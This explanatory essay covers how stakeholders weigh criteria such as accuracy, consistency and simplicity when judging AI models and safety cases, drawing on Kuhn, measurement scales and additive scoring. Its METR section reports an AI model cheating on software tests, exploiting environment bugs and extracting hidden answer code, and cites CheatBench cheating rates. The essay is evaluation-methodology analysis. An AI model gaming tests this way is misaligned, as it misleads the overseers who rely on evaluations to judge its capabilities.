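# Judging AI models and safety cases by shared criteria when stakeholders weight them differently

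## The problem of shared criteria and different weights

People who choose between AI models, or decide whether an argument for a model's safety is good enough, usually judge by several criteria, such as how often the model is right, whether its answers stay the same from one day to the next, and how easy it is to inspect. Candidates are the things being judged, whether scientific theories, AI models or safety arguments. Stakeholders are the people and bodies with a claim to influence the verdict, including developers, regulators, users and the people whom the system affects. Stakeholders can agree on every criterion and still reach opposite verdicts. Philosophers of science have argued about how this happens since the 1970s, because scientists face much the same problem when they choose between theories. Economists, decision analysts and safety engineers have developed systematic methods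 for making such judgements.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants a language model to answer nurses' questions about drug doses, and a pharmacist and a ward manager must recommend one of two models. Both accept accuracy and consistency as the criteria. They also agree on a measure for each criterion, meaning a procedure that gives a candidate a number, rank or grade on it. The measure for accuracy is the share of 1,000 test questions that a model answers correctly. The measure for consistency is the share on which it gives the same answer after someone rewords the question. Model A scores 94% on accuracy and 80% on consistency, while Model B scores 90% and 92%. Both reviewers accept these figures, but the pharmacist recommends A and the ward manager recommends B.

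Model A leads by 4 points on accuracy and trails by 12 on consistency, so the choice depends on whether a point of accuracy is worth more or less than three points of consistency. The pharmacist, who thinks mostly about wrong doses, would give up four points of consistency for one of accuracy. The ward manager would give up only one, because nurses who get two different answers to the same question stop using the system. In weighted scoring, "weight" means this rate of exchange between criteria. Testing the models on another thousand questions would make the scores more precise but wouldn't change either person's rate.

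The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes a smaller version of the same choice. A researcher fitting a curve to data can often choose between a complicated function that fits the points closely and a simpler one that fits them less well. Weighing fit against simplicity requires a value judgement.

### Kuhn's five criteria

The usual starting point is an essay of 1977 by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. Fifteen years earlier, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he had argued that proof cannot settle the choice between an established theory and a new rival. Critics replied that he had made theory choice "a matter of mob psychology". The essay was his answer, and it begins with common ground, a list of what makes a theory good:

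- Accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor the accepted theories of related matters.
- Scope: its consequences reach well beyond the facts that it first set out to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new phenomena, or to new relations among known ones.

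Kuhn thought that scientists share this list, or something close to it, and that it plays a vital role in their choices, though he did not claim it was complete. But the criteria are imprecise, so scientists may legitimately differ about how one applies to a given case. The criteria also conflict, with one favouring the old theory and another the new.

His main illustration is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with a stationary earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, in which the earth moves around a central sun. Accuracy did not favour Copernicus's system until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death, and Kepler would never have done so had he not preferred the sun-centred system on other grounds. Consistency favoured Ptolemy. Both systems were free of internal contradiction, but Copernicus's contradicted the physics of the time, which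 used a central, motionless earth to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds move slowly.

Simplicity is a harder criterion to apply because it can be measured in different ways. Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about the same labour under Copernicus's system as under Ptolemy's. But to explain only the broad features of planetary motion, such as the way planets at times appear to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Copernicus's system was simpler in this second sense, which mattered to Kepler and Galileo, but astronomers who spent their days computing positions had no particular reason to adopt it.

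Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, turns Kuhn's description into grades that an astronomer around 1600 might have given, reading simplicity in the sense that favours Copernicus:

| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |

Under the rule Boyer-Kassem favours for combining grades, Ptolemy wins if the three criteria count equally, but doubling the weight of simplicity is enough to make Copernicus win. The grades are a philosopher's reconstruction, so they don't show what astronomers of the time thought.

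A single criterion can also favor different theories in different areas. Kuhn's example is the dispute between the oxygen theory of combustion and the older phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights that chemists measured in reactions, which supporters of the phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do. But only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Each theory was more accurate in one area, so a chemist who wanted to choose by accuracy first had to decide where accuracy mattered more.

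### Many acceptable rules

Kuhn concluded that no single algorithm for theory choice binds every rational scientist. An algorithm here is a fixed procedure that takes in how the theories do on each criterion and returns the better theory. It contains what decision analysts call an aggregation rule, which turns several scores, rankings or grades into one overall result. The most familiar such rule adds up weighted scores. The pharmacist's rate of four to one gives weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for consistency, so Model A gets 91.2 and Model B 90.4. The ward manager weights the two criteria equally, so A gets 87 and B 91.

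Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that Kuhn's complaint was that there are too many acceptable algorithms, each as defensible as the next, and nothing singles out the right one. His thesis is easy to misread as a claim that no acceptable algorithm exists. The difference affects how people can respond. If many algorithms are acceptable, people can look for conclusions that the algorithms share, or settle on one algorithm by a fair procedure. If none is acceptable, they have to give up something they wanted from an algorithm. Okasha goes on to ask whether Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining rankings puts science in that worse position.

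Kuhn's view also rules out some choices. Okasha notes that a rule is plainly unacceptable if it selects a theory that scores lower than its rival on all five criteria. *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality*, a philosophical reconstruction of Kuhn's position, puts the point formally. Each criterion *i* has a function *v<sub>i</sub>* that gives a theory *t* a number between 0 and 1, and another function *f* combines the numbers *v<sub>1</sub>(t)*, …, *v<sub>n</sub>(t)* into one overall evaluation. *f* only has to rise when one of the numbers rises and the rest stay the same. A rational scientist then picks the theory with the highest evaluation.

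Stakeholders can eliminate some candidates if they all give every criterion a positive weight. Suppose a third supplier offers the hospital Model C, with 89% on accuracy and 78% on consistency. C is worse than A and B on both criteria, so it ranks below them under any positive weights, and the pharmacist and the ward manager can reject it without discussing weights. The condition doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because each is better on one criterion. Most serious choices are like this, since candidates that are worse on every criterion tend to drop out early.

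### From theories to AI models and safety cases

Both of Kuhn's difficulties carry over readily to AI models. "Consistency" could mean that a model gives the same answer to a reworded question, that its answers do not contradict one another, or that they agree with the hospital's own drug reference. The last of these is closest to Kuhn's consistency with accepted theory. A "simple" system could be one that has few components or one that is easy for the nurse to use, and a system can easily be one without being the other, just as Copernicus's system used fewer circles but did not reduce the labour of calculation. The phlogiston problem also arises, because a score of 94% over all questions may hide strong results on adult doses and weak ones on children's.

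Sometimes the candidate is an argument about a system. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Those limits matter because a model that is safe for drafting letters may be unsafe for recommending doses. Usually the organisation that builds or operates the system prepares the case, and someone outside the project reads it. In transport and medical devices, the reader is often a regulator, who grants a certificate only if persuaded by the argument. In military aviation, the readers include the people formally responsible for the risk. A safety case therefore has to communicate an argument, which test reports alone do not do.

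The same definition requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and these criteria raise both of Kuhn's difficulties. An engineer and a regulator may disagree about whether a case is compelling. The criteria can also conflict, because adding every caveat and supporting analysis may make the argument more valid but much harder to follow.

The problem also differs from the one Kuhn's astronomers faced, and most of the differences make it harder. A theory competes with a rival, but a safety case often arrives alone, and the reader has to decide whether it is good enough to accept or should be sent back. Reviewers often set a minimum requirement, a level on one criterion below which they reject a candidate whatever its other scores. The hospital could set one for its models. If it requires the same answer on at least 85% of reworded questions, it would reject Model A, which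 scores 80%, despite that model's lead on accuracy. Under weighted addition, the lead could have made up for the lower consistency, which is why decision analysts call addition a compensatory rule. Stakeholders can disagree about where to set the minimum, just as they disagree about weights.

A scientific community can also stay divided over competing theories for a long time, whereas a regulator has to answer yes or no by some date. *Evaluating Competing Theories via a Common Language of Qualitative Verdicts* (Gaertner and Wüthrich, 2015) follows a reading of Kuhn in which each scientist chooses a theory and works on it, and the community's verdict emerges from the history of those choices. Some astronomers could develop Copernicus's system while others kept to Ptolemy's, and astronomy gained from the division.

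The kind of value being weighed also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers tend to regard trading accuracy against simplicity as benign, because they take both to be signs that a theory is true. They worry more about moral, social and political values. Stakeholders are weighing values of this second kind when they set a model's errors against its cost, or harm to one group of patients against convenience for another, so the usual reassurance that scientists are weighing signs of truth does not apply to them.

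### What the reviewers disagree about

Stakeholders who say "This model is not consistent enough" may disagree with others about what consistency means, how consistent the model is, or how much consistency matters. Gaertner and Wüthrich find separate arguments in Kuhn for differences in how people interpret criteria and in how they weight them. Disputes about how well the model performs should be treated separately from both, because evidence bears on them most directly.

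Suppose the ward manager had tested Model A on her own questions and found 88% accuracy instead of 94%. She and the pharmacist could pool their questions, check the answer key and run the test again. As long as they use the same measure, more data should bring their estimates closer together. In practice, this is harder when errors are rare. If a model makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 answers, a test of 1,000 questions will show no such error about 99 times in 100. Two reviewers can then keep disagreeing about the true rate because neither has the resources to collect enough evidence. This happens often with safety cases, where the most important failures have not yet been observed.

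Evidence is less useful in a dispute about what a criterion means. No observation could have settled whether astronomers ought to use "simple" to refer to circles or to hours of computation. But evidence can show whether the dispute makes any difference. If Model B beats Model A on every proposed reading of consistency, the reviewers don't need to agree on what the word means. When the readings favor different candidates, Okasha recommends splitting the criterion. Simplicity becomes two unambiguous criteria, mathematical economy and ease of computation, and the reviewers then have to say how much each counts. Because this turns ambiguity into a question of weight, Okasha treats weighting as the more fundamental problem.

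That seems right when people can say how their readings differ, but they can't always. According to *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality*, scientists learn their criteria from examples, the examples vary from person to person, and much of what they learn stays tacit. A reviewer who cannot put her sense of "simple" into words cannot split that criterion in two.

Disagreement about how much a criterion matters is the hardest kind to settle with evidence, but evidence can sometimes help. If two reviewers care about consistency only because inconsistent answers lead to dosing errors, a trial on the wards could estimate how many errors a one-point gain in consistency prevents, and their weights should converge. If one of them, a ward manager, also thinks nurses are owed a system whose answers they can explain to a patient's family, the trial has no bearing on that part of her weight. So evidence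 can settle a criterion's weight to the extent that stakeholders value the criterion as a means to a shared end.

Philosophers disagree about how far evidence can settle disputes over weights in science. On the same reconstruction, Kuhn held that accuracy, simplicity and the other criteria are the goals of science, not means to some further goal, so there is nothing to test the weights against. The philosopher John Norton argues that facts, not value judgements, justify inductive inferences. If he is right, more of the disagreement between scientists is factual than Kuhn allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Norton's position but expresses doubt that it can remove values altogether. The criteria for AI models are more plainly means to practical ends, such as fewer wrong doses or less delay, so evidence can do more to settle the weights than it can in Kuhn's examples.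 But because the weights depend on those ends, stakeholders who want different things from the same system may still disagree about them after all the evidence is in.

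## Turning accuracy, consistency and simplicity into measures

Both reviewers at the hospital accepted that Model A scores 94% on accuracy and Model B 90%. Those figures depend on decisions about what accuracy means, which questions to ask and which answers to count as right. Other equally reasonable decisions could have put B ahead.

### From a criterion to a number

The hospital starts by defining the property it cares about. Accuracy might mean giving correct doses for any drug in the reference book, or only for the drugs that nurses on these wards ask about. Next it chooses observations. It could take its 1,000 questions from a log of calls to the pharmacy or from old examination papers, though a model's training data may have included those papers and their answers. Then it fixes a scoring rule, which turns the observations into a number. If Model A gets 940 questions right and 20 wrong,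 and declines to answer the other 40, it scores 94% when refusals count as errors and about 98% (940 out of 960) when they are left out.

The hospital then checks whether the measure is valid and reliable. A measure is valid to the extent that it tracks the property people want to know about, and reliable to the extent that repeating the measurement with new questions or a different marker gives about the same number. Reliability is usually easier to check. With 1,000 questions, the random choice of questions gives A's score a 95% margin of error of about ±1.5 points and B's about ±1.9, so A would very probably still lead on a new set. Checking validity requires evidence from outside the test, such as the errors pharmacists find when they review the model's answers on the wards. A test with no questions about children's doses could be very reliable but still predict poorly how a model would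 perform on a children's ward.

### Scales and the arithmetic they permit

Two measures can both produce numbers but permit different arithmetic. The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed the usual classification of measures in 1946, and three of his types come up often when people judge models.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Rescaling that loses nothing | Arithmetic that makes sense | Example |
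|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any change that keeps the order | Counts, ranks, medians | Grades from Poor to Very Good |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | *x* → *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Also differences and averages | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and distance from a true zero | *x* → *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Also ratios | Number of errors, response time |

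People often average ordinal grades, but which model scores higher can depend on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the grades. Suppose two nurses grade how clearly the models write. Model A gets one Very Good and one Poor, and Model B gets two Fairs. If Poor, Fair, Good and Very Good become 1, 2, 3 and 4, A averages 2.5 and B averages 2. If they become 1, 5, 6 and 7, A averages 4 and B averages 5. Both codings preserve the order of the grades, which is all the nurses supplied. The number of nurses who gave at least a Fair (one for A, two for B) is the same under either coding.

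The share of correct answers is a ratio scale if the hospital is counting errors. Model B makes 100 errors and Model A makes 60, so B makes about 1.7 times as many. As a measure of skill, it may be only ordinal, because going from 94% to 98% can be much harder than going from 50% to 54%. This matters for weighted scoring, which assumes that a one-point gain on a criterion has the same value anywhere on the scale.

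### Accuracy: right answers or honest probabilities

Write *c<sub>i</sub>* = 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly and 0 if it does not. The share of correct answers over *N* questions is

(1/*N*) Σ *c<sub>i</sub>*

This formula takes no account of how sure the model was. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, does. The model has to state a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that its answer is right, and the score is the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome:

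(1/*N*) Σ (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>*)²

Lower scores are better. An answer with a stated probability of 100% adds 1 to the sum if it is wrong and nothing if it is right. An answer at 50% adds 0.25 either way.

Suppose Model A states 100% confidence in every answer. Model B states 100% for 800 answers, all of them right, and 50% for the other 200, of which 100 are right. A still leads on the share of correct answers, by 94% to 90%. But A's 60 errors give it a Brier score of 60/1,000 = 0.06, while B's 200 answers at 50% give it (200 × 0.25)/1,000 = 0.05. Lower Brier scores are better, so B leads on this measure with the same questions and answers.

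Part of the explanation is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the model is right. B is perfectly calibrated, since it is right on half of the answers to which it gives 50%. A would be perfectly calibrated too if it stated 94% every time, but its Brier score would improve only to 0.0564, because a nurse still couldn't tell the 60 wrong answers from the 940 right ones. A good Brier score also requires a model to separate its safe answers from its doubtful ones.

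The choice between the two measures depends on how nurses respond to the model's probabilities. If they phone the pharmacy whenever the model's probability is 50%, they make 200 calls and catch all of B's errors, while A's 60 errors go unnoticed. If they ignore the probabilities, B's 100 errors get through and A is the better model. The pharmacist and the ward manager can find out which their nurses do.

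### Consistency: the same answer or no contradiction

The hospital's consistency figures compare each question with one rewording. With *K* wordings per question, a natural extension is the share of pairs of wordings that receive the same answer, averaged over all questions:

(1/*N*) Σ (agreeing pairs for question *i*) / (*K*(*K* − 1)/2)

If a model answers five wordings of a question and one answer differs from the other four, 6 of the 10 pairs of answers agree and the question scores 0.6. A stricter rule that requires all five answers to match gives it 0. Answers can also agree by chance. Two coin tosses match half the time, so 80% agreement on yes-or-no questions is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which here gives (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6.

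An alternative measure of consistency is based on contradictions between answers to different questions. Checkers assemble *M* sets of related answers, count the *m* sets that contain a contradiction, and report 1 − *m*/*M*. For example, a model might state that the daily maximum of a drug is 4 grams and, elsewhere, that a patient can take 1 gram every four hours, day and night, which adds up to 6 grams a day. If it gave the same two answers however the questions were reworded, it would still score perfectly on agreement. Conversely, a model that suggests one suitable painkiller today and another tomorrow has changed its answer without contradicting itself.

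Agreement is much easier to measure, because a program can compare the answers and the comparison requires no knowledge of pharmacology. Finding contradictions takes someone who can work out what the answers imply, and the result covers only the sets the checkers thought to assemble. Neither measure depends on whether the answers are correct, so a model that replied "5 milligrams" to every question about doses would score well on agreement.

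### Simplicity: parameters, bits and steps

For a statistical or AI model, the crudest measure of simplicity is *k*, the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Another measure is description length, the number of bits needed to specify the model plus the number needed to reconstruct the data with the model's help. Counting bits can rank models differently from counting parameters. For example, a network with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 35 gigabytes, while one with 20 billion at 16 bits each takes up 40. Description length is less objective than it sounds, because it depends on how the model and data are encoded.

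The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, puts a price on each parameter:

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *n* is the number of data points and *L* is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model with its best-fitting parameters. A lower BIC is better. With 100 data points, each extra parameter adds ln 100, or about 4.6, so it improves the BIC only if it raises ln *L* by more than 2.3. A researcher can use this to decide whether a complicated curve fits enough better than a plain one to justify its extra parameters. But the second term of the BIC measures fit, so anyone who already scores accuracy separately would count fit twice by using the whole formula as the simplicity score. Description length has the same problem. The BIC is also poorly suited to neural networks, because its derivation assumes that different parameter settings make different predictions, and in a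 neural network many settings make the same ones.

Reviewers can measure the simplicity of an argument, such as a safety case, by counting its assumptions or steps. Fewer assumptions mean fewer ways for the argument to fail. If each assumption is independent and has a 95% chance of being true, ten assumptions have a 60% chance of all being true, and five have a 77% chance. The number of steps matters more to the person who has to check them. Both counts are easy to distort. Splitting one difficult step into three easy ones makes an argument clearer but also less simple by this count. The count of assumptions falls if an author leaves one unstated, even though the argument still depends on it. Reviewers can therefore use these counts to compare two arguments only if both are written out at the same level of detail.

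### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 the scoring rule made an enormous difference when METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's measure is the 50% time horizon. To put very different tasks on one scale, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR times human experts on them and treats the longer tasks as harder. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length *t*, which one can write as

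P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls off. The horizon *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

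| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The rules measure different properties. Counting cheating as failure suits someone who wants to know how much work the model will do as instructed. Counting it as success comes closer to measuring what the model can get past an automatic marker by any means, though the resulting estimate of 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts can bias the estimate. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, this removes likely failures and lengthens the horizon. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

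The rule can change the order of two models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* compares Sol with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose figure is 16 hours. Sol falls short of that under the first rule and far exceeds it under the last. The first ordering is weak because the interval of 5 to 40 hours includes 16. METR considers none of its three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

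One remedy is to split the criterion, as Okasha recommends doing with simplicity, and measure cheating separately. The Center for AI Safety has built a measure for this, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. These numbers also require caution, because METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions affect how often a model cheats.

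The time horizon also has problems of reliability and validity that don't involve cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and too few were left to set a clear upper limit. Harder tasks would help narrow the interval, but they wouldn't by themselves answer Witkin's objection in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR acknowledged that its tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark suggests.

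METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are probably closer to real research, but they need human judges instead of an automatic marker, and the judges may disagree with one another.

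### Two scores from two harnesses

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the scoring rule does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. A program called a harness passes each game state to the model and sends the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

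The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that the model's maker designed to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. These two scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it moves. At the maximum setting, the model scores 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness. With reasoning effort set to none, it scores 35.2% and 96.7%, so for this model the harness made more difference than the setting.

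OpenAI had already criticized the Standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes how the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this result. OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings that its products use. ARC Prize replies that a future general intelligence should manage with the minimal interface, and that a shared interface makes comparisons between companies fair. It now reports scores for both setups. A hospital that will run a model inside its maker's own software has more use for the score with product settings, provided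 that those are the settings the hospital will get.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after Astra's release set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits it printed that comparison too. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large gain, but much smaller than the headlines implied.

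Small differences between scores also call for caution. ARC Prize's policy is to score a single run rather than average several, so the gap between Astra's 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% two settings lower may be chance. The percentages compare the model's number of moves with a human baseline, rather than showing the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games by this measure, even though people can solve every game in the set.

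### When lay people write the measures

METR, ARC Prize and OpenAI are expert bodies, but two studies by researchers at the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu asked people without AI training to measure fairness in a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The data covered 1,000 applicants and 20 features, such as age, savings and whether the applicant gave a telephone number.

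Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, recruited 30 people for individual sessions of nearly two hours. Each participant chose the features on which the model should not discriminate and ranked them, picked a measure of fairness for each, and set a threshold for the most unfairness they would accept. They could use eight existing measures or describe their own. One of the eight, equal opportunity, requires that applicants who truly have good credit get a good rating equally often in both groups:

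P(rated good | truly good, group 1) = P(rated good | truly good, group 2)

Another, counterfactual fairness, requires that an applicant's rating stay the same when only the feature in question, such as gender, changes.

The researchers analysed 26 of the participants, who produced 128 pairs of a feature and a measure. In 28 pairs, participants made their own measure, usually by combining existing ones. Participants chose counterfactual fairness most often, in 31 pairs. Nobody chose demographic parity, which requires equal rates of good ratings across groups and is among the measures that experts use most. Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different features.

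In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to explain fairness in their own words and then turn their ideas into formulas, with help from a prototype tool and a researcher. The participants produced 47 fairness criteria. Fifteen applied an existing measure directly, 8 combined existing measures, 6 were new measures of the model's outcomes, and 18 concerned how the model uses information, such as a rule that it must never receive an applicant's gender.

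By the researchers' count, 32 of the 47 criteria in the 18-person study (68%) were the participants' own, against 22% of the pairs in the 26-person study. Much of that gap arises because the 26-person analysis left out judgements about which features a model should use. Without the 18 criteria of that kind, the share in the 18-person study falls to 14 of 29, or 48%. Three of the six outcome measures counted as new were the false negative rate, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model rejects. Experts know this measure well, but it was not on the list that participants saw.

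Participants set strict thresholds. In the 26-person study, the average limit was 6% for counterfactual fairness on age and 3.2% for one measure on foreign workers, whereas experts often allow 10% or 20%. Limits on the participants' own measures ranged from 0.5% to 40%. Luo and colleagues caution that such percentages may not be comparable across measures. Five per cent could mean that 5% of applicants would get a different rating if their age changed, or that two groups' approval rates differ by 5 points, and these may not be equally unfair. In the 18-person study, most limits fell between 0% and 20%, and two people wanted limits that vary with circumstances instead of a single cut-off.

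The two studies provide little evidence on whether people's choices are stable. After choosing their measures, 10 of the 26 participants in one study changed their priorities. Nine reordered their features, eight of them by moving only one, and the tenth replaced one feature with another. Some people also began by demanding perfect fairness, then relaxed the limit once they thought about what was feasible. All of this happened within one session, and the researchers had just told participants that fairness measures can conflict and invited them to rank again. Neither study brought people back weeks later to see whether they would choose the same features, measures and limits, a reliability check that a test of a model would have to pass. The studies show that lay people can specify measures in detail. They don't show how common any particular choice would be among borrowers, because they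 had only 26 and 18 participants, recruited mostly through one university and social media. They also don't establish which measure a lender should use when its borrowers have specified different ones. Deciding that would take negotiation or some rule for combining the measures.

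## Setting weights and adding up scores

When borrowers want different measures of fairness, or hospital staff care about different criteria, someone has to combine several scores into one result. The pharmacist and the ward manager did this by adding up weighted scores. Decision analysts call that rule the additive model and write the overall value of a candidate *a* as

*V*(*a*) = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *v<sub>i</sub>*(*a*)

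Here *v<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is the candidate's score on criterion *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of that criterion. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If a one-point gain in the raw measurement is worth more at some levels than at others, a value function can first convert the measurements into scores that reflect this.

Suppose the hospital now wants a model to summarise patient records and has three new candidates. A doctor, a records manager and an auditor agree on their scores out of 100:

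| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 95 |

The doctor puts most weight on accuracy, the records manager on consistency, and the auditor on simplicity, because she has to trace how the system arrived at a summary.

| Stakeholder | Weights (accuracy, consistency, simplicity) | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
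|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | **77** | 71 | 63.5 |
| Records manager | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 60 | **73** | 67 |
| Auditor | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 52 | 66 | **81** |
| Average of the three | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 63 | 70 | **70.5** |

The doctor's total for A, for example, is 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 77. Each stakeholder gets a different winner. Averaging their weights makes C the winner by half a point, but moving 0.02 of the weight from simplicity to accuracy puts B ahead by 70.2 to 69.8.

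Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the three stakeholders' totals. C wins largely because the auditor's total for it is 15 points above her total for B. The other two stakeholders prefer B to C, and their preference would count for more under a rule based on rankings. Averaging also rewards stakeholders for exaggerating their weights. If the records manager, who wants B, claims weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, B wins by 70.7 to 69.3.

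### When adding makes sense

The additive model assumes that a stakeholder's trade-offs between some criteria do not depend on how the candidates do on the others. If two candidates are equal on any criteria, changing the level they share must not change which candidate the stakeholder prefers. Decision analysts call this mutual preferential independence. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with three or more criteria and some technical conditions, this independence guarantees that an additive model fits the stakeholder's preferences.

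With only two criteria, the condition requires little more than that a higher score on each is always better, so the additive model needs a stronger one, called the Thomsen condition. Here (*x*, *y*) denotes a candidate's levels on the two criteria and ~ denotes indifference. If (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>) ~ (*x*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>) and (*x*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>3</sub>) ~ (*x*<sub>3</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>), then (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>3</sub>) ~ (*x*<sub>3</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>). In an additive model, each indifference is an equality between sums, and the third follows from adding the first two, so no sum can represent preferences that violate the Thomsen condition.

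The auditor's preferences could easily violate preferential independence. If a model is right 99% of the time, she rarely needs to trace a summary and would give up a lot of simplicity for a little more consistency. If it is right 60% of the time, she has to trace summaries every day and would refuse the same trade. No single set of weights represents her preferences in both cases. She might avoid this problem by replacing accuracy and simplicity with one criterion that combines them, such as the number of errors that staff fail to catch.

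When scores are uncertain, the additive model also requires that stakeholders care only about the odds on each criterion separately, not about which scores occur together. Suppose one AI model is equally likely to be excellent on both accuracy and consistency or poor on both, while another is certain to be excellent on one and poor on the other, with even odds on which. The additive model gives the two the same expected value. A stakeholder who mainly fears a model that is bad at everything would rationally choose the second, but the additive model can't represent that preference.

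Stakeholders who accept the weights may still object to how freely strengths make up for weaknesses. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) studied how Ruhr University Bochum, in Germany, could decarbonise its energy supply by 2045. They generated 691 possible energy systems and judged them on 11 measures, from annual costs in euros to the number of lorry deliveries to the campus. Their general formula for the overall value, *g*(*v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v<sub>n</sub>*; *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w<sub>n</sub>*), allows for such objections because *g* does not have to be addition. The choice of *g* can strongly influence the result, so they advise analysts to check it with the decision-makers.

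The choice of *g* also matters at the hospital. A common alternative to adding is the weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. It penalises low scores more heavily. With the average weights, it gives A 59.2, B 69.6 and C 68.9, so B wins instead of C. Even if the doctor, the records manager and the auditor agreed on every score and every weight, they would still need to choose *g*.

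### A weight needs a range

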